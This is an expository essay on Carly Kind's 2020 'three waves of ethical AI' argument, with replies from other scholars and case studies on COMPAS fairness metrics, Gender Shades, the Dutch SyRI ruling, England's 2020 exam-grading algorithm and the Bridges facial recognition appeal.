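# Carly Kind's 2020 essay on the three waves of ethical AI

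## What the essay argued

Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, published the essay "The term 'ethical AI' is finally starting to mean something" on the technology news site VentureBeat on 23 August 2020. She uses "ethical AI" for the people, research and campaigns that try to make the development and use of artificial intelligence morally acceptable, and she divides its short history into three waves. In the first, philosophers, governments and companies listed general values for AI developers to follow. In the second, computer scientists tried to remove bias from AI systems by technical means. The third, which she saw emerging in 2020, treats AI as a question of power and justice, and Kind sides with it.

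The Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind appointed Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute* describes Kind as a human rights lawyer and former legal director of Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance by states and companies. The foundation, a British charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 with £5 million over five years. The institute's partners included the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society and techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. Kind (2020), in *Season's greetings*, says the institute was founded to build evidence on how data and AI affect people, bring diverse voices to a shared understanding of the ethical issues, and define good practice. She became its first director in July 2019. Kind wrote *Bringing transparency to invisible decisions* (2026) as Australia's Privacy Commissioner.

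The occasion for the essay was "The Ethics Panel to End All Ethics Panels", which the institute hosted in June 2020 at CogX, a technology festival that had moved online because of the pandemic. ODI (2020), the Open Data Institute's program, lists sessions there for 8 to 10 June. Kind admits that the panel's title was partly self-promotion, but it was also partly serious. She and her colleagues had lost patience with the stream of panels, opinion pieces and government reports that dwelt on abstract questions about AI, and they thought others had too.

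Kind makes three kinds of claim in the essay and moves between them without saying so. She gives a history in which the third wave "supersedes" the other two, explains why principles and technical fixes fell short, and recommends what people who worry about AI should do now. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Principles may be ineffective even if nobody has moved past them, and someone who accepts both the history and the explanation can still doubt that lawsuits and bans will do better.

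### Principles

Kind dates the first wave to 2016 through 2019 and says that 74 sets of ethics principles or guidelines for AI appeared in that time. Her link for the number, which survives in the Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *The term 'ethical AI' is finally starting to mean something* (2020), leads to the Berkman Klein Center's *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project* (2019). This is a short notice that a legal clinic at Harvard had begun to map such documents and would publish its data set later. The notice contains no total, and because it dates from June 2019, it could not have covered the second half of that year. It is safest to take the figure as a rough indication that dozens of organizations were writing these lists.

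Kind attributes the rush to the events of 2016. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and people began to ask seriously whether general AI was within reach. Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump, amid what Kind calls "algorithmically-curated chaos" on Google and Facebook. She says policymakers and technology companies panicked and asked philosophers and ethicists for codes and standards.

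Kind was disappointed by earlier writing on AI ethics. It recycled a few concepts and was too general to help anyone with a particular application. It put ethics before law, which a lawyer would consider a serious fault because a company can adopt a principle and later drop it without any court having a say. It also neglected structural injustice (disadvantage that comes from how institutions and society are arranged, rather than from one person's decision or one faulty tool) and the question of who controls the infrastructure on which AI runs.

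Kind also cites a criticism from Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital rights and regulation at University College London, about "the question of problem framing". In early debates about AI ethics, people usually assumed that AI would help solve the problem at hand. If a welfare office wants an algorithm to detect fraud, for example, a committee with a list of principles will ask whether the algorithm is fair and transparent. It probably won't ask whether fraud is the office's most pressing problem, or whether more caseworkers would do more good than any software, because someone had already settled those questions before the committee met.

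Kind writes that all this left the movement open to the charge of ethics washing, which means using talk of ethics to look responsible and avoid binding regulation. She attributes the charge to critics, but says that money from large technology companies for initiatives to write ethics codes, civil society groups and universities "underscored the legitimacy" of their criticism. This funding is evidence that the companies had a motive and the means for ethics washing. Kind doesn't name a law that a set of principles delayed or weakened, and she would need one to show that it worked.

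### Technical fixes

Kind is less critical of the computer scientists. Their field, which she calls "fair-ML" (for machine learning), set out to moderate the output of AI models by building in hard constraints or fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare how a system treats different groups. She calls the aim admirable and grants that it answered a real problem. She cites two investigations that had documented the problem: the Gender Shades study of commercial facial recognition and ProPublica's report on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending.

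Her objection is that these researchers asked whether a system works, and works equally well for everybody, and that this crowded out the earlier question of whether anyone should be using it. For example, researchers find that a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with the faces of women and people of color. Engineers treat the gap in error rates as the defect, gather more photographs of the people with whom the system does badly, and train it again, which narrows the gap. The company can now call the product fair, though nobody has had to decide whether the police should be scanning faces in a crowd. The engineers have also removed one of the best arguments against police use, which was that the system made mistakes.

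Kind also cites a harsher argument from Julia Powles, who directed a technology policy laboratory at the University of Western Australia. Powles argued that making data sets more representative "merely co-opts designers in perfecting vast instruments of surveillance and classification". In her view, it also makes members of minorities easier for machines to read, which exposes them to further harm, so a corrected system can be worse for them than an inaccurate one.

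Kind also argues that if the ethical problem is unrepresentative data, a company can present collecting more data about people as an investment in ethics. The essay gives three examples of companies that took up fairness in 2018. Microsoft published ethical principles for AI in January, listing fairness first. Facebook announced Fairness Flow, a tool for finding bias, in May, and IBM followed with AI Fairness 360 in September.

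According to Kind, the second wave failed to acknowledge that AI systems are sociotechnical. She argues that one has to understand the technology together with the people, institutions and rules around it, and that technical adjustments alone will not make it good for society. She quotes Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of African American studies at Princeton, who wrote in *Race After Technology* that "the road to inequity is paved with technical fixes".

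Kind writes, cautiously, that the second wave "may have skewed and narrowed the discourse", which is a claim about where people's attention went. An engineer who computes a fairness metric can still oppose the whole system. Whether engineers, companies and regulators considered only such metrics is an empirical question, and three company announcements do little to settle it.

Kind's history is weaker than her diagnosis. Her first two waves overlap, although "supersedes" implies that each wave replaced the one before. She introduces the second wave with the words "At the same time", and her dates support this. The ProPublica investigation dates from 2016, the year she starts the first wave, and the corporate fairness tools date from the middle of that wave. Microsoft's document of January 2018 fits either wave. It was a set of ethics principles, the typical product of the first, but Kind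 counts it toward the second because of its opening word. Philosophers and computer scientists seem to have worked on the same problem in the same years, with different training.

Nine months before Kind's essay, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale divided the field into two waves in the LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*. People in his first wave improve existing systems, while those in his second ask whether anyone should use those systems at all and, if so, who gets to govern them. This resembles Kind's distinction between her second and third waves, but Pasquale considered the two groups "largely complementary" because he thought those who find and correct errors teach the public what AI gets wrong, and those who slow its spread allow time for the corrections. He still expected clashes later, for instance over whether to add more minority faces to a facial recognition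 database.

Kind's own material fits Pasquale's word better than hers, "supersedes". She credits the limits that Amazon and IBM put on their sales of facial recognition to years of campaigning by researchers such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Buolamwini and Gebru also wrote Gender Shades, so the same people measured the bias and used the measurements to campaign against the product. "Supersedes" makes more sense as a hope about which approach ought to lead. Kind herself later called the essay "an optimistic vision", a comment reprinted in SwissCognitive's *Ethics in AI* (2020).

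### Power and justice

Kind traces the change of direction to two pieces of writing from the turn of the year. In MIT Technology Review's *In 2020, let's stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something* (2019), the journalist Karen Hao complained that many organizations' guidelines were vague and hard to implement, and that few companies could show tangible changes in how they evaluated and approved their products. Her sharpest example was Google, which had formed an ethics board with no power to veto projects, then dissolved it after an outcry over some of its members. A few weeks later, researchers met in Barcelona for the annual fairness, accountability and transparency conference of the ACM, the main professional body for computing. They discussed papers including one by Elettra Bietti of the Berkman Klein Center, who wanted the field to get past both ethics washing and ethics bashing,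 the habit of dismissing ethics as such because companies have misused it.

Hao's account is an awkward fit for Kind's third wave. She objected mostly to inaction, and among the good news of 2019 she counted researchers' renewed efforts to reduce bias in AI, which is second-wave work in Kind's scheme. She also described 2019 as the year of the greatest grassroots pushback so far, including bans on the public use of face recognition in San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville and protests by employees at Microsoft, Google and Salesforce. Kind links the word "power" in her opening to a November 2019 VentureBeat article, whose author compares power in AI to gravity, an invisible force on every ethical consideration. The third wave's methods and vocabulary were therefore both in use before the year in which Kind says it emerged.

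Kind writes that the third wave gained momentum in 2020, and she attributes much of it to the Black Lives Matter movement. Writers began to define ethical AI by social, racial, economic or environmental justice, and some replaced the term with "just AI". Kind presents a July 2020 article in *Nature* by Pratyusha Kalluri, founder of the Radical AI Network, as a model statement of this approach. Kalluri argued that when AI researchers believe their field is neutral, they overlook biased data and build systems that serve the powerful. Kalluri wanted researchers to expose systems that concentrate power and to create new ones with the communities that AI affects.

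The third wave's concerns, in Kind's account, extend well beyond the output of any one model, to problems that balancing fairness metrics would not address. She names the anticompetitive practices of large technology companies, working conditions on labor platforms, the weak bargaining position of public bodies that buy predictive software, the climate impact of training AI models, and the need to decolonize AI, a phrase she does not explain. She cites court rulings, the British protests over exam grades and the moratoria on facial recognition as signs that the new approach was getting results. She also cites less publicized government work, such as New Zealand's Algorithm Charter and the mapping of public-sector algorithms by Etalab, a French government task force.

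Kind's program consists of several methods. The Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, a research institute in New York, were developing tools for auditing and otherwise assessing algorithmic systems. Auditors, who are often outsiders, examine a system to find out how it behaves and whom it harms. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, had published a toolkit for developers and product managers. The program also includes litigation, protest, and campaigns for moratoria and bans. Kind counts tech workers among the contributors, citing Meredith Whittaker, who organized colleagues at Google before leaving in 2019, and the Amazon warehouse workers and Uber and Lyft drivers who walked out or went on strike.

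These methods have conflicting aims. An auditor examines a system that somebody intends to run and may help that person run it better, while a campaigner for a ban wants nobody to run it. Kind's program allows both, but she gives no rule for choosing between them, even though her question about whether a system should be used amounts to that choice. The list of methods also omits the other half of Kalluri's proposal, which is to build new systems with the people they affect.

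One of Kind's examples from the pandemic does not fit neatly into her three waves. Google and Apple had released a decentralized protocol that let phones warn people of contact with an infected person, and Kind credits it with keeping dozens of governments from launching invasive contact-tracing apps. She presents this as a technical advance that helped to correct an imbalance of power. It was also a technical fix from two of the largest technology companies in the world, which could set terms for elected governments because they control the phones. A reader who agreed with the earlier complaint about infrastructure might find that more worrying than Kind does here.

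Kind did not think the argument was won. As evidence, she cites the June 2020 quarrel between Gebru and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, over where bias comes from. According to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*, LeCun eventually said he had meant to blame data only for the bias of PULSE, a program that turns blurred photographs of faces into sharp ones, and not for all bias in machine learning. Gebru argued that fairness is also about society and that engineers cannot shy away from this.

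Kind closes with a failure by the Ada Lovelace Institute itself. It had invited diverse speakers to its other sessions at CogX, but the Ethics Panel to End All Ethics Panels did not include a single person of color, and she writes that critics were right to object. The institute's staff had already described a list of 56 things they meant to do differently, including whom they put on stage at events, in *Society and people*, a post of 19 June 2020. They gave the murder of George Floyd and the protests after it as their reason, and did not mention the panel. Kind concludes that the field will not change as long as it keeps giving a platform to the same kinds of research and the same people, and that Europeans and North Americans cannot define ethical AI by themselves. Her own essay is similarly narrow, since every court, government body and research institute it names is in Europe, North America,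 Australia or New Zealand.

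## The case against principles and fairness tools, and the replies

Kind complained that the principles documents repeated one another, gave no help with particular applications, and took the place of law. Several researchers had already reviewed large numbers of these documents. Their counts support most of the complaint, but not Kind's account of who wrote the documents.

### Reading the principles

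Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Kind's figure of 74 probably comes from their review, although her link points elsewhere. They write that 88% of the documents appeared after 2016, and 88% of 84 is 74. If that is her source, the figure excludes documents from 2016, when her first wave begins, and any published after April 2019, the date of the newest documents on their list.

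The figure is also low. *AI Ethics Global Document Collection* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2020) spans January 2016 to July 2019, and the team's review of the collection, *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, covers 112 documents from 25 countries. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* lists 167, and *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) reviews 200. Even those 200 are only a small part of what exists, according to Corrêa's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, partly because the team could not read every relevant language. The error does not weaken Kind's argument, which depends only on the number being large.

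Kind is half right about repetition. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and solidarity in six. The vocabulary was narrow, but people meant different things by it. Some who asked for transparency wanted companies to publish source code, and others wanted them to disclose how they use data or who is responsible for a system. Data protection offices and nonprofits mostly proposed audits to increase transparency, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

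Kind also says that philosophers dominated this wave, but of the 84 documents, companies issued 19, government agencies 18, and academic and research institutions nine. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 prominent guidelines (22 in the version published in 2020). He thought most of their authors had a background in computer science or its applications. He also found that the most popular values (accountability, privacy and fairness, each in 17 of the 21) were ones for which engineers had, or could develop, technical fixes. This makes Kind's first two waves hard to separate, because many of the same people and companies were behind both. The guidelines' omissions fit her account better, since only one of the 21, a report by AI Now, dealt with hidden social and environmental effects such as data-labeling work, content moderation and energy use.

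It is harder to establish whether the documents changed anybody's behavior. Hagendorff answers "No, most often not", but he argues mainly from theory. He reasons that a company that ignores a guideline risks some bad publicity or expulsion from an association, and that neither is much of a threat. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, cites better evidence. A meta-analysis of research on codes of conduct found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behavior unless the organization enforced it and made it part of its culture. Another study found that the ACM's code of ethics did little to change the decisions of software engineers and students.

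Mittelstadt explains the weakness by comparing AI with medicine, which has four classic principles that closely resemble those on the AI lists. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty. Developers have no equivalent of the patient, and their companies owe that duty to shareholders. Doctors have also long argued about what makes a good doctor, sometimes after disasters. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Hospitals have ethics committees and precedents for turning a word like "autonomy" into a decision about a particular patient, while AI developers have no proven method for this. Finally, a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the license to practice, while a programmer expelled from the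 ACM can keep programming.

Mittelstadt therefore argues that agreement on principles is easy to reach, since companies and their critics can all endorse fairness as long as nobody says what it requires. His remedies include licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps beginning with police facial recognition.

Kind's charge of ethics washing needed an example of companies using ethics to weaken something. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti gives one in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a journal special issue, citing Taylor and Dencik's study of the European Commission's expert group on AI. The group had spent months discussing which uses of AI should be off-limits when its corporate members insisted that "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document". The document was voluntary, so the example doesn't show that companies used ethics to block a law. The EU's later AI Act prohibits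 some uses of AI.

Luke Munn criticized principles more harshly in 2023. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, quotes him as calling them "highly abstract and ambiguous, becoming incoherent", and reports that he also objected to their distance from practice and to the lack of consequences for ignoring them. Ratti thinks some of this criticism is misdirected because it treats principles as rules, for example by complaining that a principle doesn't tell an engineer what to do. On Ratti's account, people weigh principles against one another, and a set of them works like a constitution, which gives general direction and leaves a community to work out the standards.

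That answers the complaint about vagueness well but the complaint about consequences poorly, because courts enforce a constitution and don't enforce AI principles. Ratti also relies on a community to turn principles into standards, and Mittelstadt argues that AI developers don't form one. If both are right, principles could still bind developers, but someone would first have to build the institutions.

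### Gender Shades

Kind bases her account of the fairness researchers on two investigations, and she describes one of them, Gender Shades, loosely. In that 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face in a photograph is a man's or a woman's. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. This gap could not be seen from the programs' overall accuracy, which was roughly 88% to 94%.

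Kind's essay describes the programs tested in Gender Shades as facial recognition software that made more errors on "women and people of color". Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, and one program did about as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. More importantly, the programs guessed gender, which is a different task from identifying someone. An error meant that a program took a woman for a man or a man for a woman. When the police use facial recognition, the software compares a face with stored photographs and proposes a match, and a false match can lead to the arrest of the wrong person. Gender Shades did not measure errors in matching software, though it gave people a good reason to test that software for the same gap.

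When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested the three programs, they found that all three companies had reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, much as Kind would have predicted. Julia Powles had objected to this kind of success in a 2018 article with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, arguing that better accuracy perfects surveillance. Nissenbaum's involvement fits poorly with Kind's history, which puts the philosophers in the wave of principles.

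Whether they are right about a given system depends on who runs it and why. Suppose the police scan a crowd for people on a list. With better software, they stop fewer people by mistake and track more of the people they are looking for. That should please someone who objects only to the mistaken stops, but it makes the system worse for someone who objects to the tracking. Someone who uses face matching to unlock her own phone, though, mostly gains from better accuracy. So the objection applies to particular uses, and a campaigner against one of them may still need someone to measure the errors. Bietti takes a similar view in *Technology Ethics in Action*. She thinks reviewing an algorithm that identifies white people more accurately than Black people is right but not enough, because someone must also keep it out of settings where it could do Black people irreparable harm.

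### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

In the other investigation, ProPublica's journalists took the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The false positive rate, meaning the share of people who did not reoffend who had received a medium or high risk score, was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for White defendants.

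Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong measure. About six in ten of the people the tool flagged reoffended, whether they were Black or White, so a given score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Ratti describes the dispute as being about which notion of fairness should determine how to measure discrimination.

Both sides had their numbers right, and a made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of group A and a quarter of group B reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of the reoffenders.

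| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 150 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 250 |
| People it flags wrongly | 200 | 100 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13% |

By Northpointe's measure, this tool treats the groups identically. By ProPublica's, it is three times as hard on the harmless members of group A. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general relation in 2017:

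false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders the tool flags. In the example, v and s are the same for both groups, but p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and one third for group B, so the false positive rates must differ by a factor of three. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate, the tool is useless, or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

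A designer who wants equal false positive rates therefore has to give something up. She could lower group A's rate to 13% and keep flags equally reliable in both groups, but the tool would then catch only 100 of group A's 500 reoffenders instead of 300. To still catch 300, she would need better predictions for group A, and flags would then be right 82% of the time in group A but 60% in group B. She could also raise group B's rate to 40% by wrongly flagging 300 of its members instead of 100, which would equalize the rates without helping anyone.

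Which of these she should accept depends on what happens to the people the tool flags, and arithmetic alone can't settle it. If judges keep them in jail before trial, a wrong flag does serious harm, and there is a strong case for making false positive rates equal. If a flag leads to an offer of drug treatment, it may be worse to miss someone who needs it. She should also ask where the 50% and the 25% come from. Courts and police record arrests and charges rather than offenses, so if the police watch group A more closely, some of the gap is a result of policing.

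Kind worried that technical work would crowd out the question of what people should do, but in this case it raised that question. Researchers who tried to satisfy both fairness measures proved that they couldn't, which left courts and legislatures to choose between them. Kind's worry fits vendors better, since a vendor can choose whichever metric its product passes.

Ratti also describes a case that supports her claim that AI systems are sociotechnical. A widely used health algorithm treated medical spending as a proxy for medical need. It seemed well calibrated across races, yet it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Spending is a fair guide to need only among people who can get care, so nobody could have predicted the problem from the algorithm alone. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues discovered it by measurement in 2019.

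### Setting ethics against justice

Burr and Leslie (2021) reply to Kind by name in *Ethical Assurance*. They worked at the Alan Turing Institute, one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's partners. They grant that her three waves have "intuitive curb appeal", but suspect the scheme reflects "feedback loops of Twitter trends and conference culture" more than the long-term development of applied ethics. Kind's evidence for a turning point is open to this criticism because it consists largely of a magazine article and a paper that people talked about at a conference.

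Burr and Leslie start the history much earlier. They argue that bioethics and human rights grew out of public resistance to atrocities, including genocide and the Tuskegee study. In their account, the principles were about power from the beginning and are not a recent invention of philosophers.

This reply is right about bioethics, but it doesn't show that a technology company's list of values from 2018 came out of any struggle. Mittelstadt tells much the same story about medicine, but argues that AI development has not gone through comparable moments in which a profession recognizes its obligations and turns them into specific duties. The reply answers the claim that ethical principles are inherently ineffective, while Kind made a narrower claim about the documents of 2016 to 2019.

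Burr and Leslie have a stronger argument about law. Legal demands for justice draw their legitimacy from values such as dignity, fairness and respect, so the campaigners and lawyers of the third wave are building on earlier normative work by philosophers. Burr and Leslie prefer to describe the critical, normative, technical and legal sides of the field as "interlocking dimensions" of one long effort. This view is hard to reconcile with Kind's claim that the third wave "supersedes" the principles. It doesn't answer her other complaint, because values can support a law only if someone passes it.

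Burr and Leslie also doubt some of the tools that Kind recommends, because they think audits and similar checks come "a moment too late", after developers have made the important choices. They propose adapting the assurance case, which engineers use in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A team states a goal, for example that a control system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. It then breaks the goal into narrower claims and attaches evidence to each, so that outsiders can look for gaps. Burr and Leslie would have teams do the same for goals such as fairness, throughout a project. However, engineers usually write these cases for regulators with strict standards, and without such a regulator a company could write a weak case and continue with the project.

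Bietti's reply is more surprising, because Kind presents her as one of the writers who brought on the third wave. *Technology Ethics in Action*, a later version of Bietti's paper, conflicts with some of Kind's framing. Bietti thinks it is a mistake to set ethics against law or justice, and counts doing so as ethics bashing. People make moral commitments when they write, interpret and apply laws. In her view, an ethics that ignored structural inequality would be empty, so critics who raise inequality are already doing ethics.

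Kind thinks company ethics boards and in-house philosophers mostly do little good, because the company sets their limits. She attributes IBM's June 2020 decision to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition to political pressure after George Floyd's death, not to the company's internal ethics process. She also thinks Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about individual posts, draws attention away from the algorithms that choose what users see.

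Bietti's surveillance example also shows how moral philosophy could help with a choice that Kind leaves open, between auditing a system and banning it. Campaigners need to know what their objection is before they can know which remedy to ask for. Someone who objects to surveillance because it makes people censor themselves might accept the uses that widen people's opportunities. Someone worried about discriminatory harm will want to reduce it, and an audit can help. Someone who thinks covert monitoring denies people equal respect, whatever its results, will probably want a ban.

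### Other people's waves

Other writers also counted waves. Frank Pasquale had counted two in 2019 and considered them complementary. In 2021 the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe counted three, which differ from Kind's. Her first wave concerned superintelligence and robot uprisings, her second practical problems of machine learning such as bias and explainability, and her third the environmental impact of AI.

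Her first wave has almost nothing in common with Kind's. The people who wrote principles and the people who worried about superintelligence were mostly writing about different things. Hagendorff reported that none of the 21 guidelines he reviewed discussed the danger of a malevolent general AI or threats to human existence. That is a slight overstatement, since the Asilomar principles, which he included, mention existential risk.

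Van Wynsberghe and a coauthor revised the scheme in 2024, and their version of the third wave is much closer to Kind's, though they don't cite her. They define it by a "structural turn", in which people hope to get better design by changing society's structures, rather than hoping, as in the second wave, that better design will improve those structures. Environmental impact is now one of several examples, as is Ruha Benjamin's work on race and technology, which Kind also cites. They stress that the older approaches continue alongside the newer one.

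They also offer a test that Kind's essay lacks, which is that a new wave must take up a different subject and depart on principle from what came before. Her third wave passes because its members reject the idea that better data or a better metric would be enough. Her second wave doesn't clearly pass, since she doesn't present the computer scientists as reacting against the principles.

Ratti sorts the field by aim rather than by date. "Ethics and AI" compares what a system does, and what it is for, with commitments that a society already has. "Ethics in AI" tries to build such commitments into the design, and "ethics of AI" studies how systems and the settings where people use them change each other. These roughly match Kind's three waves, but Ratti doesn't rank them or say that one replaced another. A fairness metric that ignores the politics of policing may work properly for its own purpose.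 If a company presents the metric as the answer to whether the police should use the system, the company's claim is at fault, and Kind's criticism applies to that claim.

People in the field read Kind's scheme, and Burr and Leslie rebutted it at some length, but it did not become the standard account. The closest academic work reached a similar third wave by another route. Today, some writers use the phrase "third wave of AI ethics" to refer to power, and others use it to refer to carbon emissions.

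## The essay's evidence for a third wave

Kind cited events as well as writing by people in the field. A Dutch court had stopped a welfare fraud system, British students had marched against grades set by an algorithm, judges had ruled against the police over facial recognition, and American companies had limited their sales of it. In each case, somebody with power over a system had to change it or give it up.

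### SyRI

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, linked government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labor law. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax administration and a few other bodies could jointly ask the minister of social affairs to run it. A processing agency replaced names with codes and linked the files. A risk model then awarded points for each warning sign, and anyone whose points passed a cut-off became a potential hit. The government gave parliament a few examples of these signs, including someone with several lock-up garages registering several vehicles in a short time. Analysts reviewed the hits, and the minister issued a "risk report" on the people they thought worth investigating. Agencies could use a report for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

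In March 2018 a coalition sued the Dutch state. It included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy groups and an association of psychotherapy practices, and the trade union federation FNV joined later. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) accepts more of the state's case than Kind's phrase "shut down" suggests. It agrees that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life, and it does not treat risk profiles as unlawful in themselves.

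The judges objected that nobody outside the government could check SyRI. The state kept the model, its indicators and the data for each project secret, so people had no way to defend themselves against a risk report. The judges couldn't tell whether the model singled out people for being poor or having an immigrant background, and the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". No independent body reviewed the whole set of linked data before a project began. The court concluded that the legislation did not strike the fair balance required by Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

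The court therefore struck down the provisions on SyRI, but it left in place a neighboring section of the same act that lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud. It also refused to order the state to disclose the risk model or destroy the data it had collected.

State Secretary Tamara van Ark told parliament in April 2020, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), that the government would not appeal the court ruling that had closed down SyRI. One of her reasons was that SyRI had not proved itself as a way of catching fraud. No projects were running, and no agency had asked for a new one in some time. In written questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2020), a member of parliament cited the final report on a project in Capelle aan den IJssel, where SyRI's signals had led to no further investigation, mostly because officials already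 had the information. Van Ark wanted a new instrument with better safeguards and wrote that the agencies' joint work against fraud had to continue.

According to *The Algorithm Addiction*, a 2022 investigation by Lighthouse Reports with the Dutch program Argos, the same group of agencies had continued profiling dozens of low-income neighborhoods. The agencies' warning signs included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. The minister ordered an external review, and Lighthouse Reports (2024) says the government announced in November 2023 that it would halt all neighborhood projects for detecting benefit fraud.

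Lawmakers meanwhile wrote rules for other kinds of data sharing. The Data Processing by Partnerships Act lets four existing partnerships pool data, chiefly to fight organized crime and money laundering. It was due to take effect on 1 March 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism asked for a temporary halt to data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports the commission's complaint that citizens often don't know that officials are profiling them or by what criteria. The judges in The Hague had made much the same complaint six years earlier.

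### The exam grades of 2020

The British government canceled the summer exams on 18 March 2020 because of the pandemic and promised students the grades they would most likely have achieved, according to the *Executive summary* (2020) from Ofqual, England's exam regulator. Schools sent in a predicted grade for every student in each subject and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected the predictions to be too generous overall, so it had the exam boards standardize them.

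Pearson's *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020) describes how the exam board calculated grades. The board started with the distribution of grades that a school's students had earned in the subject from 2017 to 2019. It adjusted this distribution if the 2020 students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, then assigned grades according to the school's ranking of its students. It did not use teachers' predicted grades for large classes.

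Suppose 10% of students at a school usually get an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. If this year's class of 20 has the same earlier results as previous classes, it receives two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. Even if the teacher believes that five students deserve an A, the student ranked third gets a B. Better work could raise her grade only by moving her above one of the top two students, who would then get the B instead. The board might have allowed a third A if the class as a whole had stronger earlier results, so her grade depends partly on how her classmates did in the past.

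The method needs a fair number of students to work, since three years of results from a class of four are a poor guide to how the next four will do. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades alone for classes of about five or fewer, and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15. FFT Education Datalab's *A-Level results 2020* (2020) uses music as an example of a subject in which most students would keep their teachers' grades. Because those grades tended to be higher, students in small classes had an advantage, and small classes are more common in private schools. FFT Education Datalab also found that rounding could push a school's only C student down to a D, though it didn't know how often this happened.

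Ofqual's model lowered about 280,000 of the A-level grades that teachers in England had proposed, or about 39%. Kind's figure of "tens of thousands of school leavers" is probably too low. Students received their results on 13 August and protested in the streets. On 17 August the government changed the policy so that a calculated grade counted only if it was higher than the teacher's (Education Business, *Code used to calculate qualification grades in summer 2020 published*). When the government canceled exams again in 2021, it relied on teachers instead of such an algorithm. Ordinary exams returned in 2022.

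The reversal raised the share of A-levels graded A or A* from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and it put students with cautious teachers at a disadvantage to those with generous ones. Still, the case suits Kind's argument well, even though the model was simple arithmetic with no machine learning, because she objected to using the method at all. Even if Ofqual had equalized results between boys and girls, or between rich and poor students, the grade of the student ranked third would still have depended on what other people had done in 2018.

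### Facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police mounted cameras on vans and poles, and software compared each passing face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If it found a likely match, an officer looked at both pictures and decided whether to act. If it found no match, the system deleted the person's data immediately. The force used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed the cameras had scanned his face twice, once on a shopping street and once near a defense exhibition. He sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty and lost in September 2019.

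Three Court of Appeal judges unanimously allowed Bridges's appeal on three of five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). First, the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to send the cameras. One category covered anyone of interest for "intelligence", which could mean almost anybody. Second, the force's data protection assessment was deficient because the force had assumed that the scheme respected Article 8. Third, the force had breached its duty under the Equality Act 2010 by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

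Bridges lost on a technical point about a policy document and, much more importantly, on proportionality. The judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him negligible. They refused to give that effect more weight by multiplying it by the number of people scanned, which is roughly what an opponent of mass surveillance would want.

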